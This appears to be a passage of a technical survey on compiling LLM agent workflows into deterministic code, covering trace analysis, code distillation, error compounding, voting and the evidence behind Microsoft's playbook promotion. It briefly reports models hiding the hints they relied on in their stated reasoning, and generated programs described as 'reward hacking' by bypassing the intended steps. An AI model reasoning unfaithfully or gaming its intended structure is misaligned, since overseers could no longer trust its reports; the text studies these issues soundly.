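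TraceCompiler produced no executable workflow for this task. Its instructions also forbid leaving such a choice to a model at run time, on the grounds that the model would have less evidence than was available during the analysis. That is doubtful here, because the model would have the user's request, which would probably specify whether to add or remove. Stopping was still safer, though a log with exact operation names and identifiers might have made stopping unnecessary.

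El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that two cases establish little. They don't report how often TraceCompiler would stop this way across the 56 kinds of task, though they call that the number that matters for adoption. They didn't measure the cost of the analysis, so they claim no net saving. They also warn that a compiled workflow may go wrong silently when an app changes its interface, whereas an agent that rereads the documentation could adapt.

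The largest test ran a simplified version of the dependency rule, with no model involved, on synthetic conversations about travel that contained 15,775 known dependencies. This version found 94% of them, and 93% of the dependencies it reported were real. When each call was instead linked to the next one, 58% of the links were real dependencies.

They also checked where that accuracy came from. After the simplified rule had eliminated the sources it could, an average of eight earlier calls remained, and it picked the most recent. When they picked one at random instead, the share of real dependencies fell to 40%. The test is therefore good evidence for choosing the most recent plausible source, but provides little evidence about how to rule out the others. The full version, which uses a model to rule out sources, got 248 of 250 right, but in a single run with a model whose version they didn't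 record.

### Branches that no run took

A trace records the path an agent took but doesn't show whether another path would have worked. El Yadouni and Li first claimed that the payment workflow needed two ways of finding a recipient, because both appeared in the traces. When they ran each way alone, the phone's contacts were enough for all three runs. Their first account of the friend list was also wrong, because their test code dropped the search term and page number and so looked only at the first page of friends.

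The same gap can leave a workflow without steps it needs. If every recorded expense claim were under the cap, the traces would contain no example of how to handle one above it. More runs help only if they include such cases, so the variety of successful runs before a promotion matters more than their number.

A regular pattern in recorded runs may also reflect how the agent was designed more than what the task needs. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge this limitation in the AppWorld traces, which all came from one agent design. The surest test is to run the proposed replacement on the same cases. This is easy in a simulator, but a developer can't repeat real payments to see what else would have worked.

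### Reasoning that may not have produced the answer

Pseudo-tool induction relies on what a model writes about its reasoning, so the doubts about chains of thought from the first section apply to it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often didn't mention a hint they had relied on. If a model relies on something without writing it down, induction can't label it. And if the model routinely writes a check that has no effect on its answers, that check may become a pseudo-tool. Keeping only runs with correct answers doesn't solve this, since a model can reach a right answer without using the reasoning it wrote.

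In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) looked for this problem inside individual steps. They prompted a Claude Sonnet model to write its reasoning as if it were the trace of a Python program, with named steps and stated inputs and outputs. The model wrote the whole trace itself, without running a program. The trace looked modular, so they tested whether each step depended only on its stated inputs.

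One task was to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as one where the footballer Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. The model named the athlete's sport, named the sport in which the action occurs, and compared the two. Cohen and Cohen removed one of the two sports from the comparison's inputs, which should have made the step impossible. Accuracy did not fall (it was 97.4% before the change and 98.4% after) because the model could still read the missing sport elsewhere in the trace.

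They then ran the impaired comparison separately, giving it only its stated input. Its output matched the original 57% of the time. When they put the new output into the trace and let the model continue, the model often added another comparison and used that instead, so the final answers were as accurate as before and did not reveal the fault.

Such hidden dependence was uncommon in ordinary language tasks. Cohen and Cohen restricted 25 steps from 12 tasks to their stated inputs, and three showed a significant change, though one of those may have been an artefact of the test. They also measured 16 steps whose outputs could be checked by code, and these were right 97.5% of the time within a full trace and 91.0% when run alone. The model dates from 2024 and newer ones may differ, but a step's accuracy inside a large call can overstate how well it will work after a developer separates it from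 that call.

Some wrong answers can't be traced to a single faulty step. Cohen and Cohen read every trace that led to a wrong answer in a sample from 23 tasks. In 22% of those traces, no step's output was clearly wrong. The error was in the sequence of steps, most often because the model had copied a value from the wrong place. If code passes the values between steps, the model can't make this copying error.

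Separate calls also give better evidence about what caused an answer. Reppert and colleagues point out that if a second call receives the first call's reasoning and has no other information to solve the task with, that reasoning must have contributed to the answer. This condition is easy to break by accident. If the call that judges an expense claim receives the photograph of the receipt along with the extracted amount, it can reread the photograph and ignore the amount, and the trace won't show whether it did.

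## When is a step specified well enough to become code?

Recorded runs can show that a step is worth replacing, but the programmer or model writing the replacement also needs to know what the step should return for each input. Sometimes a person can state the rule, such as the cap of 60 euros a head on the expense claim. If not, there may be examples of inputs paired with right answers, from which the programmer or model can work out the rule.

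### Signs of a usable rule or a usable set of examples

Code can apply a rule only to things it can find in its input. The cap is easy to apply because the code receives an amount, a currency and a number of diners, each in its own typed field. If the code received the photograph of the receipt instead, the rule would be just as clear, but the code would have nothing to apply it to.

A finite set of outputs helps mainly with testing, because the developer can collect cases for every possible answer. It doesn't guarantee that there is a rule for choosing among them, as the business-purpose labels show.

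The best sign that a step is specified well enough is probably that people who apply the written rule separately get the same answers. Two people in the accounts department could test this by each working through the same twenty claims. Wherever their answers differ, the rule probably has a gap. For example, it may not specify whether the tip counts towards the 60 euros or whether a baby counts as a diner. Even if nobody has thought about such questions, the code will apply the same answer to every claim.

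A date can be easy to match as text and still have an unclear meaning. ProgramAsWeights' *tool calling* describes a system that uses small neural functions to extract the city from a weather request or the ticker symbol from a question about a share. The system handles dates with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and fixed answers with a lookup table. In one example, "next Monday at 9:30am" becomes 2026-03-23T09:30. That phrase is easy to match, but similar phrases are ambiguous. On a Wednesday, "next Friday" means in two days to some people and in nine days to others. A regular expression matches the phrase under either reading, so somebody has to choose which date the code should return.

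A set of examples is usable only if people agree on the answers, though they needn't be able to explain them. If they disagree about half the answers, collecting more examples won't help. The inputs should share a format so that code can locate the values it needs. The set also needs to include unusual cases, because code written from English receipts will probably mishandle the decimal comma in "45,00 euros".

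### Generated code for function calls

XY-Corp's *Compiled AI* (April 2026) tests the limits of turning a written specification into code. A model writes the code for a workflow once, before any real cases arrive, and the code then runs without the model. The user writes the specification in YAML, a plain-text format for structured settings, and the model adds small pieces of business logic to ready-made templates.

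The generated code has to pass four checks: a scan for security flaws, a check of syntax and types, a trial run in an isolated environment, and a comparison of its outputs with known correct ones. If it fails any check, the model tries again, up to five attempts in total. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code in the experiments.

One experiment used 400 tasks from a benchmark that, according to *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, tests how well models call functions in response to users' requests. The documentation page *BFCL* includes a task whose expected answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, a call that computes the chance of exactly 5 successes in 20 attempts. The function has a name, each argument has a type, and the scorer checks for an exact match.

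The generated code completed 384 of the 400 tasks (96%). In the other 16, it ran but gave wrong outputs, and the comparison with known outputs caught them all. XY-Corp concludes that every workflow that passed the checks was fully reliable, but this is less impressive than it sounds because workflows had to match the known outputs to pass.

XY-Corp counts the failures as 16 out of 400 compilations, so each task apparently got its own program. A program that ignored its input and always returned the expected call could have passed. The result is good evidence that a strong model can usually write code that produces an already known answer, but weak evidence that the same code would handle the next user's request, with different numbers or wording. XY-Corp's calculation that the code breaks even after about 17 runs assumes that it can handle those later requests. The results for this experiment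 also don't include the accuracy of a direct model call, so the 96% success rate has no baseline.

### Regular expressions against invoices

The other experiment is more informative because one design had to handle many different documents. XY-Corp used 5,680 invoices from DocILE, a benchmark for extracting information from business documents. It scored each method on key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, and on each invoice's individual lines.

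| Method | Key fields right | Line items right |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Fixed code with narrow extraction calls | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| One direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Tool-using agent (LangChain) | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| Several cooperating agents (AutoGen) | 77.8% | 78.9% |

XY-Corp reports a gap of 80 percentage points between regular expressions and the direct call in its text, but its table shows a gap of 59.7 points on key fields. The 80-point figure may come from comparing regular expressions with a perfect score, since that gap is close to 80 points.

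Fixed code that made narrow model calls matched the direct call on key fields and beat it by about six points on line items. In that design, code decides which extraction to run and when, and each extraction has a fixed prompt and output format. Code was therefore good enough to run the process, though in this attempt it wasn't good enough to read the fields.

The attempt was probably not fair. The regular expressions did especially badly on customer names (10.1%) and currency amounts (9.2%). The result for amounts is surprising, unlike the one for names, because *SEED* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses money as its example of something that a regular expression extracts well. The expression can look for a dollar sign followed by digits, commas and points.

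XY-Corp's expressions may have been poor, and they may also have matched the wrong amounts. An invoice can show a price for each item, a subtotal, the tax and a total, and a pattern for money matches all of them. The guide to XY-Corp's code doesn't state who wrote the expressions, how many there were, or whether anyone revised them after seeing the errors. The 20.3% is therefore best read as the score of one set of expressions, not as the limit of what code can do.

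Better expressions would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it, because the invoices differ in layout, language and field position. But the lead authors work for a company in this business, and the design that did best is the one they recommend for most production workflows. They also note that no other system had adopted their evaluation framework, so an independent comparison with carefully built rules would be useful.

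### XY-Corp's decision rule

From these two experiments XY-Corp derives a rule for choosing a design:

- If every step has a well-typed answer and the workflow is predictable, generate code for all of it.
- If the order of the steps is clear but some of them depend on meaning, use fixed code with narrow model calls. XY-Corp's medical example works this way, with a model reading the patient's notes and code applying the insurer's rule.
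- If the workflow itself has to be discovered during the run, use an agent loop.

The division is sensible, but a well-typed answer is a poor test for the first case. An invoice total is well-typed, since it is a number, yet the regular expressions got more than 90% of currency amounts wrong. Whether code can produce the answer depends at least as much on the step's input as on the type of its output.

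XY-Corp partly recognises this, since it describes the invoices as "semantic" inputs and the function-calling tasks as structured ones, but the function-calling benchmark also consists of requests from users. Another difference between the experiments may matter more. The function-calling checks compared each program's output with a known answer to its task, whereas the regular expressions had to work on thousands of invoices that nobody had tailored them to. This may explain part of the gap between 96% and 20.3%.

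The rule also assumes that users can write an accurate specification. XY-Corp calls this a fundamental problem and says specifications often take several rounds of refinement.

### What two systems from 2023 found

Arora, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views* that a single attempt at generated code can be badly misleading. Their system, Evaporate, turns a collection of documents into a table. In one version, a model read every document. In another, the model read a small sample and wrote a Python function for each column, such as a film's running time, and these functions then processed the whole collection.

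Arora and colleagues tested code and direct reading on 16 collections, including film websites and reports on medical devices. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system found. With one function per column, code scored 13.8 points lower than direct reading. They then generated many functions for each column, discarded those that looked bad on a sample, and combined the results of the rest in a weighted vote. This version scored 10.1 points higher than direct reading.

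More than 40% of the generated functions scored below 25, so a developer who had tried just one could easily have concluded that the job was unsuitable for code. XY-Corp's regular expressions may have had the same problem. But Evaporate had an easier job because documents in one collection tend to share a format. In the medical-device reports, for example, the approval number always starts with a "k". The main model was text-davinci-003, released in 2022. Current models would presumably be much better at both reading the documents and writing the functions, so it is unclear which method would work better today.

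Empty results were also ambiguous in Evaporate. The document might not have contained the value, as with the college of a basketball player who never attended one, or the function might have missed it because it looked for a lowercase "k" and the report had a capital. A person who writes such a function can specify when it should abstain, but the generated functions contained no such logic.

Arora and colleagues dealt with this by having the model read up to ten sample documents. If it found a value in most of them, the system treated an empty result from a function as an abstention. Otherwise, the system treated an empty result as a sign that the value was absent. A developer designing a new step can more simply give "not present" its own output value, so that an empty result always means the function abstained.

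SEED, from the same year, includes abstention from the start. Given a plain-language description of a data-cleaning task, it chooses among four methods: generated code, stored answers to similar questions, a small model trained on a large model's answers, and a call to the large model. The code-generation prompt requires code that leaves uncertain cases unanswered. Those cases go to the next method. The large model, which usually comes last, always answers.

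Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a simple ordering keeps the expected cost lowest. For each method, SEED estimates p, the share of records that it passes on, and C, its cost per record. It then runs the methods in descending order of:

```
priority = (1 - p) / C
```

Suppose code settles 60% of records for 0.01 cents each and a small model settles 90% for 0.1 cents each. Dividing the fraction settled by the cost in cents gives priorities of 60 and 9, so the code runs first even though it abstains more often.

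The user also says how much accuracy they would give up, for example 10%, and SEED looks for the cheapest combination that stays within that limit on test data. Measured results therefore replace much of the judgement about whether a task is specified well enough. The developers still make that judgement for some tasks. For example, SEED by default uses only the large model to decide whether a table is relevant to someone's question.

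### Writing code from a step's recorded behaviour

Kumar and colleagues apply the same idea to a single step of a workflow. Their method, code distillation, tries to replace a pseudo-tool with a Python function:

1. Collect the pseudo-tool's inputs and outputs from recorded runs. The developer can restrict these to runs that ended in a right answer.
2. Give a strong coding model the function stub and the pairs, and ask for several candidate functions.
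3. Run each candidate on all the training pairs and pick the most accurate.
4. Show the model the cases that this candidate got wrong, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. Test the result on held-out cases, which played no part in writing it, and keep it only if errors of commission are rare.

The last test doesn't count abstentions, because after one the workflow just makes the model call it would have made anyway. A function that answers a third of the cases correctly and abstains on the rest is therefore worth having, while one that answers every case and gets 5% wrong may not be, even though it saves more calls.

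This makes the method useful for steps that are only partly specified. For the expense claim, a distilled function might return "business" whenever the attendees include someone on the company's client list, and abstain otherwise. Nobody would have to define a business purpose in general. But the function would misclassify an employee's dinner with an old friend who happens to be a client, and held-out cases would reveal the error only if they included such a dinner.

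The method's main weakness is in the first stage, because the recorded outputs come from a model and are sometimes wrong. Keeping only runs with right final answers removes only some of the bad pairs. If the held-out cases come from the same recordings, the final test measures how often the code disagrees with the model, which can differ from how often the code is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues tried the method on hand-built workflows for 13 benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the code, they report that 12 pseudo-tools across 7 benchmarks passed all the checks, but in the same sentence they say that 7 pseudo-tools are algorithmic enough to express in code. The second 7 may be the number of benchmarks, repeated by mistake. On either count, the method replaced no pseudo-tools in the other 6 benchmarks.

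They present this as evidence that many pseudo-tools can become code, which is true in absolute terms, but the proportion looks more modest. Their 19 hand-built workflows have between one and ten pseudo-tools each, and any 13 of the workflows have at least 34 in total. If the 13 benchmarks come from that list, even 12 replacements would be about a third at most. The designers had also turned some pseudo-tools into ordinary Python by hand beforehand, so the method could only work on the rest.

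### Workflows that stopped using a model

The same method can be applied to the root interface, which represents the whole task. The coding model then receives descriptions of all available tools, traces of successful runs, and hand-written workflows for other tasks. Its instructions say that returning nothing is always better than returning a wrong answer.

Kumar and colleagues meant this to produce Python that called the pseudo-tools in a better order, but on three tasks the resulting code didn't call any model.

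| Task | Hand-built workflow | Distilled workflow with no model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip through several cities | 21%, $0.37 | 97%, $0.00 |
| Check basketball teams' plans against NBA rules | 61%, $1.49 | 100%, $0.00 |
| Plan meetings | 37%, $0.57 | 100%, $0.00 |

The costs are for model calls per 100 cases and exclude writing the code. The hand-built workflows used DeepSeek-V3.1, which is weaker than today's best models, so the accuracy gap might be smaller with a current model.

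These programs, some hundreds of steps long, used regular expressions to extract the facts from each request and then searched for a solution. This suits trip planning because a program can try thousands of itineraries and reject every one that breaks a constraint, whereas a language model that writes out a plan token by token easily loses track. Kumar and colleagues point out that many benchmark problems are hard for language models but not hard to compute.

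Kumar and colleagues nevertheless call the result "reward hacking", in quotation marks. The term normally describes a system that earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Here, the designers wanted workflows built from named steps that a person could follow, and the generated programs bypassed those steps. The researchers leave auditing such programs to future research, but also say that most of the programs generalised well to new cases.

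For trip planning, the label seems harsh. A competent programmer would also solve the problem by searching for an itinerary that satisfies the constraints, and anyone can state those constraints as a rule. Reading the request is riskier. The test and training cases come from the same benchmark, so they presumably share the same few sentence patterns. A real traveller might write "a long weekend in Lisbon, then somewhere warm". If the expressions match nothing, the code can abstain and the model takes over. It would be worse if they matched only six of seven cities and the search returned a valid trip that left one out.

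Kumar and colleagues accept that such shortcuts depend on simple language, and their other results support this. On three tasks based on short stories, including the murder mysteries, the learned workflows all kept calling a model. Distilled workflows with the hand-made tools scored 61% to 67% on these tasks, and the hand-built workflows scored 58% to 68%. On medical scores that follow an explicit formula, the distilled workflow got 70% and the hand-built one 81%. The formula is fully specified, but the workflow first has to extract the patient's values from a description of the case.

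The perfect score on the NBA task deserves more caution than the one for trips. It is based on 46 test cases, and four other learned workflows for the same task scored between 26% and 74%. The one that scored 26% cost only $0.05 per 100 cases, so it too had mostly stopped calling a model. Kumar and colleagues don't identify the programs that failed to generalise, but this may be one of them.

For trips, two more learned workflows reached 100% without calling a model. They came from a different method, in which a strong model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) repeatedly rewrites a workflow and keeps the changes that help. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the version that did best on the evaluation cases. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain three programs that solve the task in nearly every case.

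The learning methods didn't find such solutions reliably. The rewriting method ended at 11% when it started from the hand-built trip workflow. Distillation reached 100% on meetings with the induced pseudo-tools, but only 27% with the hand-made ones. Yet the successful program ended up making no model calls. A failed attempt to write code for a step is therefore poor evidence that code can't do it. A developer who suspects that a step is really a search or a calculation should try several times, from different starting points.

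### Games, where the environment marks the answers

Code distillation depends on recorded answers, which may be few or wrong. Game software can supply as many reliable answers as a developer wants, because it checks every move. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) used this feedback to have a model write code that checks its own moves. They were responding to a chess competition in which 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves, even though the rules of chess are completely specified.

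Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two functions for each game, one to propose a move and one to check whether a move is legal. The program then used them to play up to 1,000 moves at a time, stopping when the code crashed or made an illegal move. The model revised the code using up to five of the failures and their error messages. The search kept many versions of the code and chose which to revise next by balancing versions that already worked well against ones it had barely explored.

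Some of the games normally list the available moves in their text, but Lou and colleagues removed these lists so the code couldn't copy them. Training took 14.5 rounds of revision on average, though chess took 64. In fresh test runs, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

During play, the model proposed a move. If the move was illegal, the code rejected it and the model tried again with a warning in its prompt. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with this checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, the checker raised Flash's average score from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. The code checked legality, which is defined by rules, and the model chose among the legal moves.

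The perfect legality score shows only that the moves the code let through were legal. A checker that also rejected some legal moves could still score 100%. For example, a chess checker that left out en passant, a rare kind of pawn capture, would never allow an illegal move, but it would sometimes block the best one.

Lou and colleagues then removed the model from play altogether in the 16 one-player games and let code choose every move. The training score now depended on success as well as legality. With r as the game's reward, between 0 and 1, it was:

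```
H = 0                if the code makes an illegal move
H = 0.5 + 0.5 × r    otherwise
```

This took 89.4 rounds on average, about six times as many as the legality checker. The finished code scored 0.870, and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort scored 0.844. But GPT-5.2 did better in five individual games and the code in only three, with eight ties. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times because of cost, while the code played each one 20 times. The two performed roughly equally, which is remarkable because the code makes no model calls and was written by an older, smaller model.

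Lou and colleagues didn't try this for two-player games. A good move depends on what the opponent will do, and strong programs usually work that out during play by searching through possible continuations. To do the same, the generated code would need an accurate simulation of the game, which they consider difficult for games played through text. The rules of chess specify which moves are legal and who has won, but not which move to make.

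## How much error can a step tolerate, and what evidence is enough?

An illegal move does little harm in a game because the software rejects it and the player can try again. Few business processes make errors this easy to correct. How much error a step can tolerate depends on whether a later step catches its wrong outputs, whether anyone can undo the result, and whether the step could have abstained without much loss.

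In the expense claim, a model call reads the receipt and should report three diners. If it reported zero, the division would fail and the program would stop. If it reported two, the cost per head would be 94.50 euros, the program would reject the claim, and the employee would probably complain about the miscount. If it reported four, the cost per head would be 47.25 euros, the program would approve a dinner that was over the cap, and nobody would have a reason to complain. The step can tolerate far fewer errors like this last one, so a single accuracy figure for the call is not enough.

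Some systems can reverse their own mistakes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft platform that repairs faults in the Azure cloud network. It saves a device's configuration before changing it, checks the device's health afterwards, and restores the old configuration if the check fails. This limits the damage from a bad setting, but it can't undo an outage that customers have already experienced.

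Abstaining adds little work when the fallback is a model call that the workflow would have made anyway, as in code distillation. It is more of a burden when an engineer on night duty has to step in. Even then it may be the better choice, which is why TraceCompiler stopped when it couldn't determine whether to add or remove songs.

Models rarely abstain unprompted. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models tasks that required a series of calls to simulated online services, along with tools for asking a question or reporting that they were stuck. In 219 failed runs on the longest solvable tasks, the models used those tools seven times. On some other tasks, which no model solved, they used the tools in only eight of 1,710 attempts. A developer who wants a model call to abstain should probably allow "unclear" as an output and test whether the model uses it.

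*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model to show how detection and reversibility affect the chance that an error ends in failure. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a contaminated run recovers with probability r and fails for good with probability b, so the share of errors that end in failure is b / (b + r). If both are 10%, half of all errors end in failure. Raising r to 40% through better checks cuts that share to a fifth without making any step more accurate.

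### Errors along a chain

If a task has N necessary steps, each is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then:

```
P(all N steps are right) = p^N
```

If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed 82% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it stays above one half for 692 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long for the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in a model's single-step accuracy can matter a great deal for long tasks.

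The formula assumes that every step is equally hard. *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors in long puzzles cluster on a few hard steps. A chain of nineteen perfect steps and one that is right 82% of the time succeeds about as often as a chain of twenty steps that are each right 99% of the time, but a developer has only one step to fix in the first chain.

It also assumes that errors are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which planting wrong answers in a model's earlier output made its later answers less accurate. Separate calls with restricted inputs reduce this effect because a later call doesn't see the earlier reasoning, but it still receives any wrong value the earlier step passed on.

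Dependence can also make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts. Wan and colleagues, who work at the software company Postman, tested the same subtasks alone and in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of subtasks on their own. Multiplying the pass rates for each model and set of subtasks predicted that 41% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74% did. (Both figures leave out two sets of tasks where many chains defeated every model.)

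Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passed if its final result and any earlier results the grader required were right, so a model could get other subtasks wrong or skip them. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, so the experiment doesn't show that chains of 20 necessary steps are safe. The other likely cause is that a model that handles the early subtasks in one simulated service tends to handle the later ones too. The experiment shows that a developer can't work out a whole program's reliability by multiplying test scores for its parts, and has to test the program end to end as well.

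In 169 of the 219 failed runs mentioned above, the model made all the required changes but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Two of the simulated services accounted for 167 of those runs.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A function that mishandles decimal commas misreads every German receipt, and resubmitting the claim produces the same error. A model call with the same overall error rate might spread its errors across claims from the whole company, and a second attempt would usually succeed.

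If a model's errors vary between runs, a program can call it several times and take the most common answer. Three independent calls that are each right 95% of the time produce a wrong majority in 0.7% of cases. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that voting among narrow calls made exact arithmetic reliable in a chain of 196 dependent tool calls.

But errors are rarely independent, because the same model with the same prompt tends to make the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

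```
effective votes = N / (1 + (N - 1) × ρ)
```

At a correlation of 0.3, eight calls are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Adding more calls can't raise this above 3.3, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

Voting probably helps less now than it once did. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early study in which voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, and a later one in which the gain shrank as a model's single answers improved. Results from Wan and colleagues, who ran every task five times, fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini passed 69% of its attempts but passed only 42% of tasks all five times, so many of its errors varied between runs. For the most capable models, these two rates differed by 1.8 to 3.8 points, which means they mostly failed the same tasks every time. Some of those tasks, which every model failed, may have had incomplete instructions.

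Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% right, while the best single model got 91%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate, which are the ones a team would most want on a panel. The Microsoft platform requires several model calls to agree before it makes a critical decision, which protects against an error in one call but much less against an error the calls share.

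A panel of models can use a voting threshold other than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to choose how many should agree when false acceptances and false rejections aren't equally harmful. It also finds that adding more models doesn't remove all the risk, because models share some errors.

Running each failed case ten times is a simple way to tell random errors from consistent ones. If most runs give the right answer, retries or voting may be enough and the step can stay with the model. If the same wrong answer recurs, voting would only add cost. The developer could then change the prompt, or write code if the step follows a rule.

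### Progressive crystallization at Microsoft

The platform that repairs Azure's network also has a procedure for moving work from models into code as evidence accumulates. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, divides its playbooks (procedures for handling one kind of incident) into three types:

| Type | How it works | Reproducible | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: agent-orchestrated | An agent loop investigates within set limits | About 50% | 10,000–50,000 |
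| 2: hybrid | A fixed workflow calls a model only to interpret, classify or summarise | About 90% | 1,000–5,000 |
| 1: deterministic | Code makes all the decisions | 100% | None |

A new kind of incident always starts with the agent loop, which can read any data within its limits but needs a person's approval to change anything. Once the platform has verified a fix, it turns the trace into a template by listing the tool calls in order, identifying the conditions behind each branch, and working out which calls depend on which others. It also replaces details such as device names with parameters and marks where a person has to approve.

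To move from the agent loop to a hybrid, a playbook by default needs:

- at least 10 successful runs and no safety violations
- the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs
- a pass on every acceptance test, which the platform generates from earlier successful traces
- no recent case in which a person overrode it.

At this stage of promotion, a fixed rule replaces any model step that keeps giving the same classification, and a narrower model call replaces any step whose reasoning varies but whose outcome is stable.

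A playbook can move from hybrid to code only after at least 50 successful hybrid runs, and the model's classifications must be at least 99% consistent. The new rule has to cover every variation seen in the inputs and pass the full set of tests without a model. A person then reviews the logic. Malik ties these permissions to a playbook's own record, so switching to a more capable model doesn't give it more autonomy.

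The platform automatically demotes a playbook to a type that relies more on a model if the playbook fails to run, breaks a safety rule or stops passing its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke the parser in a deterministic playbook. The platform demoted the playbook to hybrid so that a model could read the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

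This worked because the parser failed visibly. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the parser might have used the wrong ones. The acceptance tests would not have caught this, because they came from traces in the old format. The platform's health check after each repair might have caught it, but only if the wrong number led to a visible fault.

After eight months, code handled about 45% of runs, hybrids 30% and agent loops 25%. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%, while the number of incidents had roughly doubled to tens of thousands a month. The figures are plausible, since the new mix would use 72% fewer tokens than agent loops alone, based on the midpoint of each token range.

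The same arithmetic suggests that most of the saving came from replacing the agent loop with a fixed workflow, and little from the final promotion to deterministic code. If every deterministic run had remained a hybrid, token use would still have fallen by about 68%. Writing the last steps as code made runs faster and fully repeatable, but a company interested mainly in cost could stop at the hybrid stage.

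All these results come from one organisation, and its own engineer reported them. Malik acknowledges that he made no controlled comparison, so changes in model prices or in the kinds of incident could explain part of the fall in cost. He says quality held up because fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary or wrong and none affected customers, but that figure covers the whole platform. Without separate error rates for code, hybrids and agent loops, we can't tell whether promotion made a playbook more or less accurate. He argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety because of properties such as reproducibility and auditability, but a playbook can have these properties and still make the wrong repair.

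### What 10 or 50 clean runs establish

If a step fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

```
upper bound = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

After 10 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, so they can't rule out a step that fails a quarter of the time. After 50, the bound is 6%. The true rate is probably lower than the bound. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that if all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh run, after ten clean ones, would be one in twelve.

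For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the "rule of three". Turning the exact formula round gives the number of clean runs that a given tolerance requires:

| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

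Microsoft's threshold of 50 runs therefore can't establish 99% consistency. With one classification per run, a single disagreement would lower the observed rate to 98%, so the model has to agree in all 50. A model whose true consistency is 95% would still agree in all 50 about 8% of the time. Even with 99 agreements in 100 runs, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 4.7%. Collecting 299 runs would be easy for a daily incident but could take years for a rare one.

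The bound also applies only if the runs are independent. If one broken switch triggers 50 alerts and the same playbook handles them all, they are closer to one run than to 50. Wan and colleagues adjusted for this kind of dependence when they analyzed the tasks that all 19 models failed. If the models were independent, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than 14.6% of such models would pass within five attempts. But the models came from only about seven separate training efforts, and counting them as seven independent units raises the bound to 34.8%.

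Testing until a step has a clean streak also weakens the evidence, because a poor step will eventually have one by luck. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that an agent that fails 10% of the time will take 202 runs on average to get 29 clean runs in a row. To keep the stated confidence, a developer has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a statistical test that accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

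Human approval makes a clean record harder to interpret. In Microsoft's agent-loop stage, a person approves every change. If that person blocks the bad ones, the successful runs reflect the reviewer's judgment as much as the agent's. The rule against recent overrides helps, but the reviewer may have stopped reading closely after a dozen good proposals.

The 50 hybrid runs have another weakness as evidence for the final promotion, because they test the model about to be replaced rather than the new code. The code has to pass the recorded tests, but whoever wrote it may have worked from the same records. It would be better evidence to run the code alongside the hybrid on new incidents and compare their answers before letting the code act.

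Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the answers were right. Suppose a model always classifies a loose cable as a software fault, and the playbook restarts the device. The alarm then stays off until after the monitoring period ends, so the platform records a success. Promoting this step would write the model's consistent mistake into code.

The tolerable failure rate should depend on what a failure costs. If a model call costs one cent and an undetected mistake costs 60 euros, replacing the call with code saves money only if the code makes less than one extra mistake per 6,000 claims. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 6,000 takes about 18,000 runs without a failure. A company with 100 claims a day would need about six months of testing to save one euro a day.

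Very low failure rates are impractical to confirm by counting runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that confirming a rate of one in a billion would take roughly three billion clean runs, and instead analyses the program to prove that most of its inputs cause no failure. For a rule as short as the 60-euro cap, a person can get similar assurance by reading the code.

### Stating the tolerance in advance

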